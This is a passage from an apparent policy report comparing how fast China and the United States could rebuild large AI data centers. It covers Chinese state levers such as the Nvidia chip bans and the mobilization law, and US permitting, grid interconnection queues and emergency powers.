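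Beijing influences local governments through officials' careers. Higher officials set targets for lower ones and promote those who do well. Xi has added new measures of performance, but economic growth still counts most. In many places a local official also acts as "chain chief" for an industry, working with its leading company to solve problems with suppliers. A chain chief could get a data center its land and permits quickly.

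Provinces often duplicate one another's investments because they chase the same targets. In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces kept proposing projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" Some of the resulting computing centers stood idle. Beijing has since tightened audits and rules on local investment. DiPippo and colleagues cite research suggesting that centralization under Xi has made local governments more obedient but less inclined to experiment.

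### The new whole-nation system

For a few technologies, the leadership tries to coordinate all these channels. The original "whole-nation system" concentrated people and money on a single national goal, such as building the atomic bomb or winning Olympic medals. The new whole-nation system keeps the central direction but adds private companies, competition for projects, and investment funds. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, now ranks above the ministries involved.

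One way the party-state directs companies is by publishing a list of technical problems that hold China back. Qualified teams choose a problem, sign a commitment to solve it by a certain date and receive money they can spend fairly freely. The state can then help create a market for the solution by writing standards and telling public bodies to buy it.

Xi applied the "new national system" to AI on April 25, 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI development should make full use of the system and rely on China's own technology. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met on June 3 to turn this into a program. Its minister, Li Lecheng, presented the meeting as a response to Xi's instructions. The ministry wanted more computing power, better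 coordination of general and industry-specific models, high-quality industrial data, and faster use of AI in factories. It also promised technical standards, tax incentives, and help in attracting investment.

The ministry took 39 days to get from Xi's speech to that meeting, which produced a list of priorities. Johnson's account of the meeting contains no deadlines, budgets or tasks for particular companies. The episode shows that a speech by Xi has to be turned into many smaller decisions before anyone installs a chip, though Chinese leaders could certainly move faster in an emergency.

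Official Chinese sources, which have an obvious interest in praising the system, credit it with rapid progress in Covid vaccines, lunar exploration and semiconductors. The record in semiconductors is mixed, because China is still behind in the most advanced chips after more than a decade of concentrated effort.

### The orders to stop buying Nvidia chips

Some of the quickest instructions are never published. A regulator phones a company's managers or summons them to a meeting, and they treat what they hear as an order. The public learns of these instructions from unnamed sources, if at all. Most of the evidence about Beijing's orders on Nvidia chips came from such sources.

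In mid-September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within American export limits, and several Chinese companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Days earlier, Beijing had declared that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown*, 2025).

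The companies seem to have obeyed within the week. They reportedly told their suppliers to stop all work connected with the chip, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*. The order's scope was less clear. The Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). A manager who hears such an order by telephone may also be unsure of its limits, and has good reason to be cautious.

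Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade measures worldwide, lists later restrictions. One, reported on November 5, 2025, barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. Early-stage projects reportedly had to remove chips they had already installed. The order relied on state funding for leverage, since an investor in a state-backed project can't easily ignore the state's conditions.

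Another, reported on January 14, 2026, hurt much more. It restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024 and was far better than anything else the company could legally sell in China. Donald Trump had agreed in December to allow those sales, but Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and said it worried about the security of American ones. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had still earned the company nothing in China.

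Chinese AI companies were struggling to find enough computing power, and in July officials partly relaxed the restriction on buying H200s. They told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that each could buy some if it explained how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total was likely to be under 200,000, while a single data center can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, seven months after the restriction began. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

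By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25.

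The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. At the H100 price given earlier, that many chips would cost almost $19 billion, nearly eight times what Nvidia sold to China in that quarter, so if the figure is right, most of the stock probably had no buyer yet. In that case, Beijing was keeping its own companies from enough chips for six clusters of 100,000. Officials would have been able to greatly increase the computing power available for Chinese AI just by withdrawing their objection, without building a factory or ordering any company to act.

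To keep training in the meantime, the companies placed chips abroad and rented time on Nvidia chips owned by foreign cloud providers. In early November 2026, Nvidia began to restrict these rentals by telling such providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). At home, provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered cheaper electricity to data centers with Chinese AI chips, which use more power for the same work. Through these discounts, local governments in effect paid part of the cost of Beijing's preference for domestic chips.

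The case is strong evidence that Chinese regulators can stop large private companies from doing something they badly want to do, within days and without publishing a rule. It is weaker evidence that regulators could order a rebuild, because a company can cancel a purchase after a phone call but needs chips, electricity and months of skilled work to build a cluster. Beijing also took much longer to relax the H200 restriction than to impose it, because officials had to weigh the companies' need for computing power against their own hopes for Chinese chipmakers.

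### Military-civil fusion and the mobilization law

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian and military industry, research and infrastructure serve each other. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Party set up a central commission for it, chaired by Xi. Below the commission, ministries and provinces match military needs with civilian suppliers, open some laboratories to both sectors and help private firms qualify for defense work. Officials use the phrase less in public now that Washington cites it as a reason for sanctions, but DiPippo and colleagues still treat the policy as a direct link between industrial upgrading and military modernization.

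Procurement records show that the military depends on companies outside the old defense industry. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and found 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. A larger CSET study of 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found that state-owned defense groups and their institutes were among the biggest winners, but most organizations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership.

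Military institutions also buy foreign hardware. In October 2026, a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought Nvidia H200 chips despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

These records leave out secret contracts, which probably go more often to the state-owned groups, and mostly concern applications such as drones, image recognition and data analysis. They show that the military buys from many civilian firms, much as the Pentagon does, but not that it could train a frontier model itself or that it directs the companies that can.

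For emergencies, China has the National Defense Mobilization Law, which took effect on July 1, 2010. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the standing committee of the national legislature can decide on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the Central Military Commission may act immediately and report to the legislature at the same time. Xi leads the Party and the military commission and is also president, so these steps would not take long.

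Once mobilization begins, the state may requisition civilian property if its reserves can't meet the need in time. The law covers facilities, premises, vehicles and other materials, which would very probably include a data center and its chips. Owners must comply. The state must return what it can after use and compensate them for loss or damage, but they have no equivalent of the *Youngstown* case to rely on. The government may also take control of energy supplies, transport and information networks, and order factories to switch to military production.

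The law also obliges men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, with some exemptions, to perform defense service, which means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. The DPA, by contrast, excludes employment contracts. Training a model for the military could arguably count as supporting its operations, though the law's drafters were probably thinking of drivers, doctors and repair crews. The state would also find it harder to get good ideas from researchers than to make them report to a laboratory.

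In late 2022, provinces and cities across China began opening national defense mobilization offices, many of which grew out of local civil air defense offices. Their creation moved day-to-day mobilization work from military commands to civilian governments. Their work includes surveying what local companies could provide in a war. Some foreign commentators took the offices as a sign that China was preparing to fight over Taiwan. In a rebuild, the offices would be most useful for their surveys, which could save officials some of the weeks that an American office would spend finding out who owns what.

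China seems never to have ordered a national mobilization under this law, so nobody knows how well its requisition powers would work on a modern technology company. Using them would also signal to every other government that China considered itself close to war. The leadership has little reason to start with these powers when it can get most of what it wants from Alibaba through an informal request.

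### How much of this is command?

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that AI has become a national project in China, and that companies such as DeepSeek can get capital, contracts and state data only by accepting duties to the state. They have to share data, follow the state's standards and, in major state projects, contribute intellectual property to national pools. He calls this "unambiguous state integration" and says it makes American export controls hard to enforce, since any civilian data center might end up serving the military.

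Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang explain why China's approach to scaling*, compare the Chinese state to a platform company like Apple, which sets the rules for other businesses and lets them compete. The government chooses a direction, opens test zones, coordinates standards and helps create demand. Private firms then compete so hard that many barely make a profit, and the government has sometimes had to restrain them. In 2022 Baidu received the first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis, and within three years Chinese companies were running robotaxis in more than 20 cities in China.

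The two sides disagree partly because they use different evidence. Johnson relies mainly on plans, laws and accounts of official meetings, which are good evidence of what leaders want. Yang and Zhang look at who runs the leading firms and how those firms behave in the market. They concede that the system produces chronic overcapacity and bad investments, and that the United States is often better at breakthroughs. They think the United States may well keep its lead in the most advanced models while China gains more from using AI cheaply and widely. If so, China's way of organizing competition was not designed for a race to produce one frontier model as soon as possible, which is the race considered here.

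The Nvidia episode supports Johnson's view of the state's power to forbid. But the companies also found computing power abroad, and by July officials were asking them how many chips they needed. A similar negotiation took place in 2023, when the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, scholars criticized the draft in public, and the final version three months later was much milder.

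According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders tighten their control over technology companies when they feel confident about the country's technology and loosen it when they feel behind, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If a treaty collapsed and Beijing thought the Americans were ahead, this pattern suggests it would ease restrictions on Alibaba and DeepSeek. But in 2023 the leaders were also worried about a weak economy and needed private companies to grow. If they instead feared an American military lead, they might relax the rules on what models may output while supervising the people who train them much more closely.

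## What slows data center building in the United States, and what could an emergency waive?

Getting power was the slowest step in the hypothetical rebuild above, and it usually is for a large new American data center too. Suppose the government wants a site that draws one gigawatt, roughly as much electricity as 800,000 homes use. The site would hold somewhat under half a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The builder needs land, permits, electricity, data halls and hardware, and can work on most of them at once.

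### From an empty site to a training run

The builder first has to find a site and get the local government's consent. Rezoning commonly takes six months to two years, and a lawsuit can undo it. Prince William County, Virginia, approved a data center campus of more than 2,000 acres in December 2023, but a judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not given proper public notice.

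Federal environmental review is less of an obstacle than its reputation suggests, because a privately financed data center on private land often doesn't need it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they fund, permit or carry them out. Data centers on federal land usually need such a study, as do interstate pipelines that bring gas to a site. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for a short assessment and two years for a full impact statement.

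The Clean Air Act requires an air permit before construction of a gas plant or a large bank of diesel backup generators. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under federal standards. They have up to a year to decide on a complete application for a large source of pollution, and they often approve smaller sources within months.

The wait for a grid connection varies most. Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years. A data center also needs a substation, with transformers that reduce the voltage of the transmission lines. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. A developer who wants to generate power on site instead has to find gas turbines. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, told investors in December 2025 that it had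 sold all its production through 2028 and most of it for 2029.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major American operator typically takes about 24 months to get from project approval to running chips. The estimate covers both sites that use grid power and sites that generate their own, but excludes earlier work on land and planning. The last part of construction is fairly quick. Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network. Buying the chips takes about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the builder can order them during construction.

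### Jensen Huang's three years

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that building an AI supercomputer in the United States takes about three years from breaking ground to operation, while in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). He was warning about China's advantages in construction and energy.

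Three years is toward the slow end for building a gigawatt data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, though some of the completion dates were still projections. A company can start training models long before the campus is finished. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power for its first phase, 147 megawatts (MW), after 13 months. By December 2025 it was running about 100,000 GB200 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

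Elon Musk's company xAI has built faster than anyone else. In 2024 it took 122 days to build Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and by its own account it started training 19 days after the first rack arrived. But xAI started with an empty appliance factory, and the cluster needed only about 150 MW. xAI also ran gas turbines on trailers before its main grid connection was ready, arguing that temporary units needed no air permit. The county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first arrived.

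xAI projected that its second site, Colossus 2, would reach a gigawatt in February 2026, 12 months after construction began. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centers listed the site at 946 MW for computing equipment alone. With cooling included, it had very probably passed a gigawatt within about 19 months of the start of construction, possibly later than xAI projected but well ahead of Huang's estimate.

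Companies have strong reasons to hurry even without a government order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over the facility's life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. So xAI and OpenAI have already avoided the delays that money and a well-chosen site can prevent. An emergency order would help them less than it would help an ordinary developer waiting in Virginia.

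### Two ways to join the grid

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia. Utilities such as Dominion own the lines.

A data center that wants grid power applies to the utility that owns the local lines. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and lists the upgrades they need. PJM then checks that the changes won't harm the wider network. A large data center that wants full, uninterrupted service will probably have to wait until the utility completes every necessary upgrade, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a briefing by the law firm Foley.

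The developer of a new power plant applies directly to PJM and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. The developer has to put down a deposit and prove that it controls the site. PJM studies projects in groups, in three phases, and a developer can drop out after each phase. Each developer pays for the grid upgrades its project makes necessary. A withdrawal can change which upgrades the remaining projects need and how much each developer pays, so PJM may have to redo part of the study.

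The old queue was much easier to enter, and it had filled with about 2,700 projects, mostly solar, wind and batteries. PJM was used to studying a few large plants a year, so it stopped accepting new projects while it worked through the backlog. That took four years, during which costs rose and most developers gave up, as Jon Gordon of the industry group Advanced Energy United explains in Inside Climate News' *Natural Gas Dominates PJM’s First Reformed Grid Queue, Driven by Data-Center Demand*.

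PJM has cleared the backlog from its old queue, but the new queue is also large. In August 2026 it accepted 715 projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts, about half of it gas, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). It expects to finish studying them in 2028. Another 51 gigawatts already have signed connection agreements, but developers have abandoned many of those projects or are struggling with state permits and late equipment. Faster studies would not help developers who already have permission to connect but lack a turbine.

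Other regions have long queues too. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had about 125 gigawatts of power plants and batteries in its study groups when federal regulators approved faster procedures in November, according to *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026).

### How short of power is PJM?

PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and attributed 30 of them to data centers. It has trouble finding enough plants to meet that demand. Its capacity auctions pay plants to be available in a future year, and PJM (2026) announced that the July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Power Magazine reported that only 525 MW of the capacity bought came from new or upgraded plants, compared with 2,668 MW two auctions earlier.

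But forecasts of data center demand are unreliable, partly because developers may apply to several utilities for power and then build only one data center. PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

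The regional shortage is less of an obstacle to a single emergency project than it looks. One gigawatt is about 0.7 percent of the roughly 149 gigawatts that PJM and the utilities that arrange their own supply secured for 2028–2029. The shortage matters mainly in the few hours a year when demand peaks, and a training run can save its progress and pause during those hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Norris and colleagues, estimated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over a year. That estimate concerned generating capacity, though, and a particular site may still lack lines that can carry a gigawatt.

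### What on-site generation avoids

A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection avoids the interconnection queue and utility upgrades, but it needs turbines, a gas pipeline, an air permit and spare generators in case one fails. If the plant also connects to the grid, PJM has to study only the output planned for the grid. For example, if a 1,000 MW plant supplies 900 MW on site, PJM studies the other 100 MW, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Revisions to Enable Co-Located Load Data Centers and Generation*.

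Builders who can't get enough large turbines can use many small turbines, piston engines or fuel cells instead. These usually cost more per unit of electricity, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. Texas attracts the largest projects because it has plenty of gas and relatively few regulatory obstacles, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most of the state is also on its own grid, which is largely outside federal regulation.

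Under interruptible service, a data center connects early and agrees to reduce its use when the grid is short of power. In June 2026 the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, won federal approval to offer such service for up to seven years while a customer waits for new plants or lines. The Southwest Power Pool can also conduct a separate, faster study for a power plant built for a large user no more than two substations away.

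### What Washington has changed

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to speed federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW or cost at least $500 million, along with their power equipment. It directed agencies to exempt more projects from detailed NEPA review, presumed that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not trigger a review, and called for the use of federal land. It did not change local zoning or utilities' waiting lists.

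In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made NEPA easier to satisfy. It ruled 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah railway, that judges should defer to agencies on how much to study and that agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects that might follow. Two months later Congress let developers pay a fee to halve the deadlines for review. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow reviews further and give opponents 150 days to sue.

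In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land on several bases. Paducah once had a uranium enrichment plant that could draw more than a gigawatt, so high-voltage lines already lead there, though a new user would need to check who relies on them now.

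The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has moved more slowly. It regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate sales to final customers. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large users. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to fix their own rules or explain why they were fair. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) notes that this was less than the administration wanted. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Willkie, 2026), another law firm's briefing, argues that separate orders tend to cause less litigation than a national rule.

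FERC found in its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), that PJM had no specific study rules for large new users, which FERC proposed to define as those of 50 MW or more. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

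FERC rejected most of PJM's proposed solution, which included cutting power first to large users that had not arranged matching new supply. On October 9, the commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, almost 13 months after Wright's request, PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a single review that would take a year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

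### What an emergency order could remove

Environmental reviews are the easiest delay to shorten. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and in April the Interior Department cut its reviews of many energy projects on federal land to about 14 days for a short assessment and 28 days for a full statement. In May the department approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. Opponents can still sue, but the Supreme Court's decision has made it harder for them to win.

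A project's place in the queue also depends on rules. PJM (2026) noted in July that FERC has allowed it to expedite studies for up to 10 requests for large new or expanded plants each year. FERC could presumably approve a special track for one military project within weeks. Engineers would still have to check that the connection was safe, and the utility would have to build the upgrades.

The strongest emergency power over the grid is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In wartime, or in an emergency such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity, the energy secretary can order temporary connections and require companies to generate or deliver power. A company is not liable for breaking an environmental rule if it had to do so to obey such an order. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

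The Trump administration has used this power freely. In May 2025 it ordered that the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan stay open, then renewed the order repeatedly. During a winter storm in January 2026 it let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. To power a training project, the secretary might order an old plant to keep running and a utility to deliver its output. But nobody has used section 202(c) to supply one new data center ahead of other customers, and a court might doubt that a planned project counts as an emergency. The section also provides no way to order new power plants or permanent lines.

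Air permits are harder to waive for a privately owned plant than for a federally owned one. The president can exempt a federal agency's source of pollution from many Clean Air Act requirements for a year at a time if the national interest is great enough, but cannot exempt it from the federal emission standards for new equipment. A government that owned the turbines could therefore move faster than a company could.

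### What needs local or state consent

States and local governments control zoning on private land, and a presidential emergency declaration doesn't override it. The federal government could build on its own land or take private land by eminent domain; otherwise it would have to persuade a county to allow the project. Under a 1931 law, the government gets title to the land it takes as soon as it files a declaration of taking and deposits the estimated price with a court, provided Congress has authorized and funded the purchase.

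Many counties would be hard to persuade to accept data centers. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

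These votes were about ordinary commercial projects, and a town might feel differently about a military one after a treaty with China collapsed. But the complaints would remain, and a developer in a hurry would probably choose a place that already wanted the project.

States also approve most power plants and transmission lines, along with many of the rates that large customers pay. Governors can be willing to work with the federal government. In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states met with White House officials and called for a special purchase of new power supplies. They wanted data centers that had not arranged their own supply to pay for it.

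### What no order can remove

A factory needs months to wind and test a large transformer, even for an urgent order. A rated order under the Defense Production Act can move the project ahead of other customers, and officials could also look for spare or half-finished equipment that fits. Utilities keep some spare transformers for storms and breakdowns, so taking one would leave other customers more exposed to outages. Officials would have trouble finding enough equipment for ten such sites at once.

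Skilled labor is also easier to secure for one project than for many. The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site has more than 5,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. One priority project could attract enough workers by paying well and housing them nearby. At Abilene's ratio of workers to capacity, building 100 gigawatts at once would require about 417,000 workers, and the government can't use the Defense Production Act to draft them.

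The table gives rough estimates for a new one-gigawatt site. The third column assumes that officials use every legal power available and that the courts let them. Nobody has tried most of these measures on a data center.

| Step | Usual time | With emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | 6–24 months | Weeks on federal land, otherwise little change |
| Environmental review | None, or up to 2 years | Weeks |
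| Air permit | 3–12 months | Weeks for a federally owned plant |
| Grid studies | 1–2 years | Weeks to a few months |
| Transformers and grid upgrades | 2–3 years or more | About a year with diverted equipment |
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more | About a year with diverted or smaller units |
| Construction to first running chips | 12–24 months | 9–12 months |

Because the steps overlap, the first chips at a new site might run after about a year, and the full gigawatt would take longer. OpenAI moved at close to that pace at Abilene without any emergency.

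### Sites that already have power

A treaty that left data centers in place would make most of these steps unnecessary. If it removed only the chips, the owner would mainly have to reinstall them and test the network. That should take less than Epoch AI's 150 days, which include fitting out an unfinished interior. xAI's 19 days would be hard to match with old or mixed hardware.

Such a site could lose its advantage during a long treaty. A utility might promise the unused power to a factory or another town, and the owner might sell the transformers while prices were high. The government could prevent this by paying owners to keep their connections and equipment, but the treaty would have to permit it. Chinese inspectors might reasonably object that an empty hall with a gigawatt of power was meant to shorten American breakout time.

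## How fast can China build, power and use AI data centers?

A large American site would probably wait longest for power, and many observers think power is China's biggest advantage. China added a record 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about twice Germany's total capacity, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Solar panels made up 315 gigawatts of that and wind turbines 119. The pace has since slowed, but China's electricity industry association expected the country to add more than 350 gigawatts in 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026).

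### How much power is spare?

China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The highest demand the business outlet Yicai had reported that summer was 1,557 gigawatts, on August 7 (林, *全国用电负荷再创新高*, 2026). On paper, China therefore has well over twice the capacity it needs. David Fishman, who studies Chinese electricity, told Fortune in 2025 that the country's reserve margin, its spare capacity as a share of peak demand, had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. American grids usually keep about 15 percent, according to Roytburg's *AI experts return from China stunned* (2025).

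Much of that margin disappears on a windless evening. Without its 1,330 gigawatts of solar and 710 of wind, China has 2,120 gigawatts, or 36 percent more than the August peak. Breakdowns and dry rivers reduce that further. Of the roughly 400 gigawatts that China added in the year to June 2026, only 110 were coal, gas, hydropower and other plants that operators can turn up on demand, according to *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高* (刘, 2026). An energy official warned then that some regions might run short on hot, windless days or after sunset.

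A data center in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows the difference between installed capacity and usable power. Since July 2025 it has had its own 300 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar capacity, with some batteries. 中国青年报's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026) puts the expected output at just over 800 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 91 MW. At that rate, a data center drawing a steady gigawatt would need more than three gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, and another source of power for calm nights.

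The spare plants also have to be in the right place. Wind and sun are most plentiful in the north and west, while most electricity users are in the east. Ye (2025) explains in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* that China has long-distance lines that can carry more than 340 gigawatts eastward, but that selling renewable power between provinces is still difficult because output varies and transmission is expensive.

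None of this would stop a single urgent project. One gigawatt is less than a tenth of a percent of China's peak demand, and Fishman points out that the country could run its idle coal plants more. Officials can also cut off other users, as Sichuan province did during a drought in August 2022, when it closed factories for days to save electricity for homes. A large national build-out would be harder to supply. Chinese data centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and the government expects 800 billion by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Meeting that forecast would require adding an average of about 14 gigawatts of steady supply every year.

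### Who decides on a grid connection?

A developer usually starts with a city or county government, which wants the investment and controls the land. In August 2026 Chicheng, a county northwest of Beijing, allotted land to three AI data centers, one planned for 409,600 chips. The county's publicity office promised to help the projects start construction and operation early (张 (2026), in *河北赤城：推进项目加速落地 构筑算电协同产业新格局*).

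The province's planning commission then reviews the project's energy use under the NDRC's rules on efficiency and location. State Grid, or another state-owned grid company in some regions, studies whether its lines can carry the load and designs the connection. Local governments approve most new lines and substations within their own province, in line with national plans, and the NDRC approves the biggest lines between provinces. Beijing can settle a dispute among any of these bodies, whereas developers in Virginia have no equivalent authority to appeal to.

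The engineering still takes a long time. Wang Zesen, a researcher at the State Grid subsidiary that serves northern Hebei, including Chicheng, told Yicai Global that local governments can get construction started quickly, but that connecting a site to a substation of 220 kilovolts or more takes at least three to five years. Yang Kun of Envision, a Chinese energy company, says an ordinary connection takes 12 to 24 months, according to 郭 (2026), in *智算中心上演交付竞赛，算电协同迎来双向基建大考*. Wang's figure is for the largest connections in an area where data centers already use more than a tenth of the electricity, so it may be high for the rest of the country. But even Yang's range is no shorter than the time a well-placed American site needs, so China's lead in building power plants doesn't give it an equal lead in connecting data centers to them.

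A data center can avoid part of the wait by running its own line to a wind or solar farm, as the one in Ulanqab does. By September 2026, 24 provinces had published rules for this, but local authorities had approved only 12 such projects for computing, according to *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026). Data centers can also offer to use less power when the grid is short of it. In a test in August, 11 of them in northern Hebei freed more than 100 MW within about ten minutes.

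If Beijing ordered State Grid to connect one site first, it could also order transformer makers to supply that site first, because Chinese factories make most of the country's transformers. The United States can't use rated orders to compel factories abroad.

### How long does construction take?

A Huawei sales manager quoted by 郭 said that data centers in China took 18 months to deliver in 2025 and now take 10 to 12 months or less. Envision's Yang expects six to nine months once the design is final. Builders save time by building the power, cooling and server rooms as container-sized modules in factories, then assembling them on site, though even a shortage of stainless steel pipe can delay the whole job. Huawei and Envision sell this equipment and have reason to understate delivery times. If the figures are right, Chinese builders are somewhat faster than most American ones, which take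 12 to 24 months to get their first chips running, but slower than xAI was in Memphis.

China has also built some very large sites. A campus in Huailai, near Beijing, has 700 MW of computing equipment in operation, according to 北京日报's *官厅湖畔崛起算力“超级大脑” 驱动京津冀乃至全国的“数字大脑”高速运转* (2026), but it mostly serves internet companies' apps. Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu, had no large server halls when the government made it a national computing hub in 2021. Its growth since then is impressive, but it took four years to reach roughly the computing power of 110,000 H100s by the end of 2025, judging by the official count in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

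The closest thing to a frontier cluster built entirely with Chinese chips is in Zhengzhou. The NDRC said in July 2026 that 60,000 chips were running there (刘 (2026), in *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). In September the state newspaper Global Times described the site as a 100,000-chip cluster that had been operating for more than a month (Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*). Either number would be an achievement, though a Chinese chip is generally less powerful than one of Nvidia's best.

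### The boom and glut of 2023–2025

China has already built AI data centers in a hurry, and many stood idle. In 2021 the NDRC announced the East Data, West Computing program, which designated eight regions as hubs and encouraged companies to build data centers in the west, where land and electricity were cheap. The western data centers were meant for work that could tolerate a delay, such as storing backups, while those in the east would handle anything urgent.

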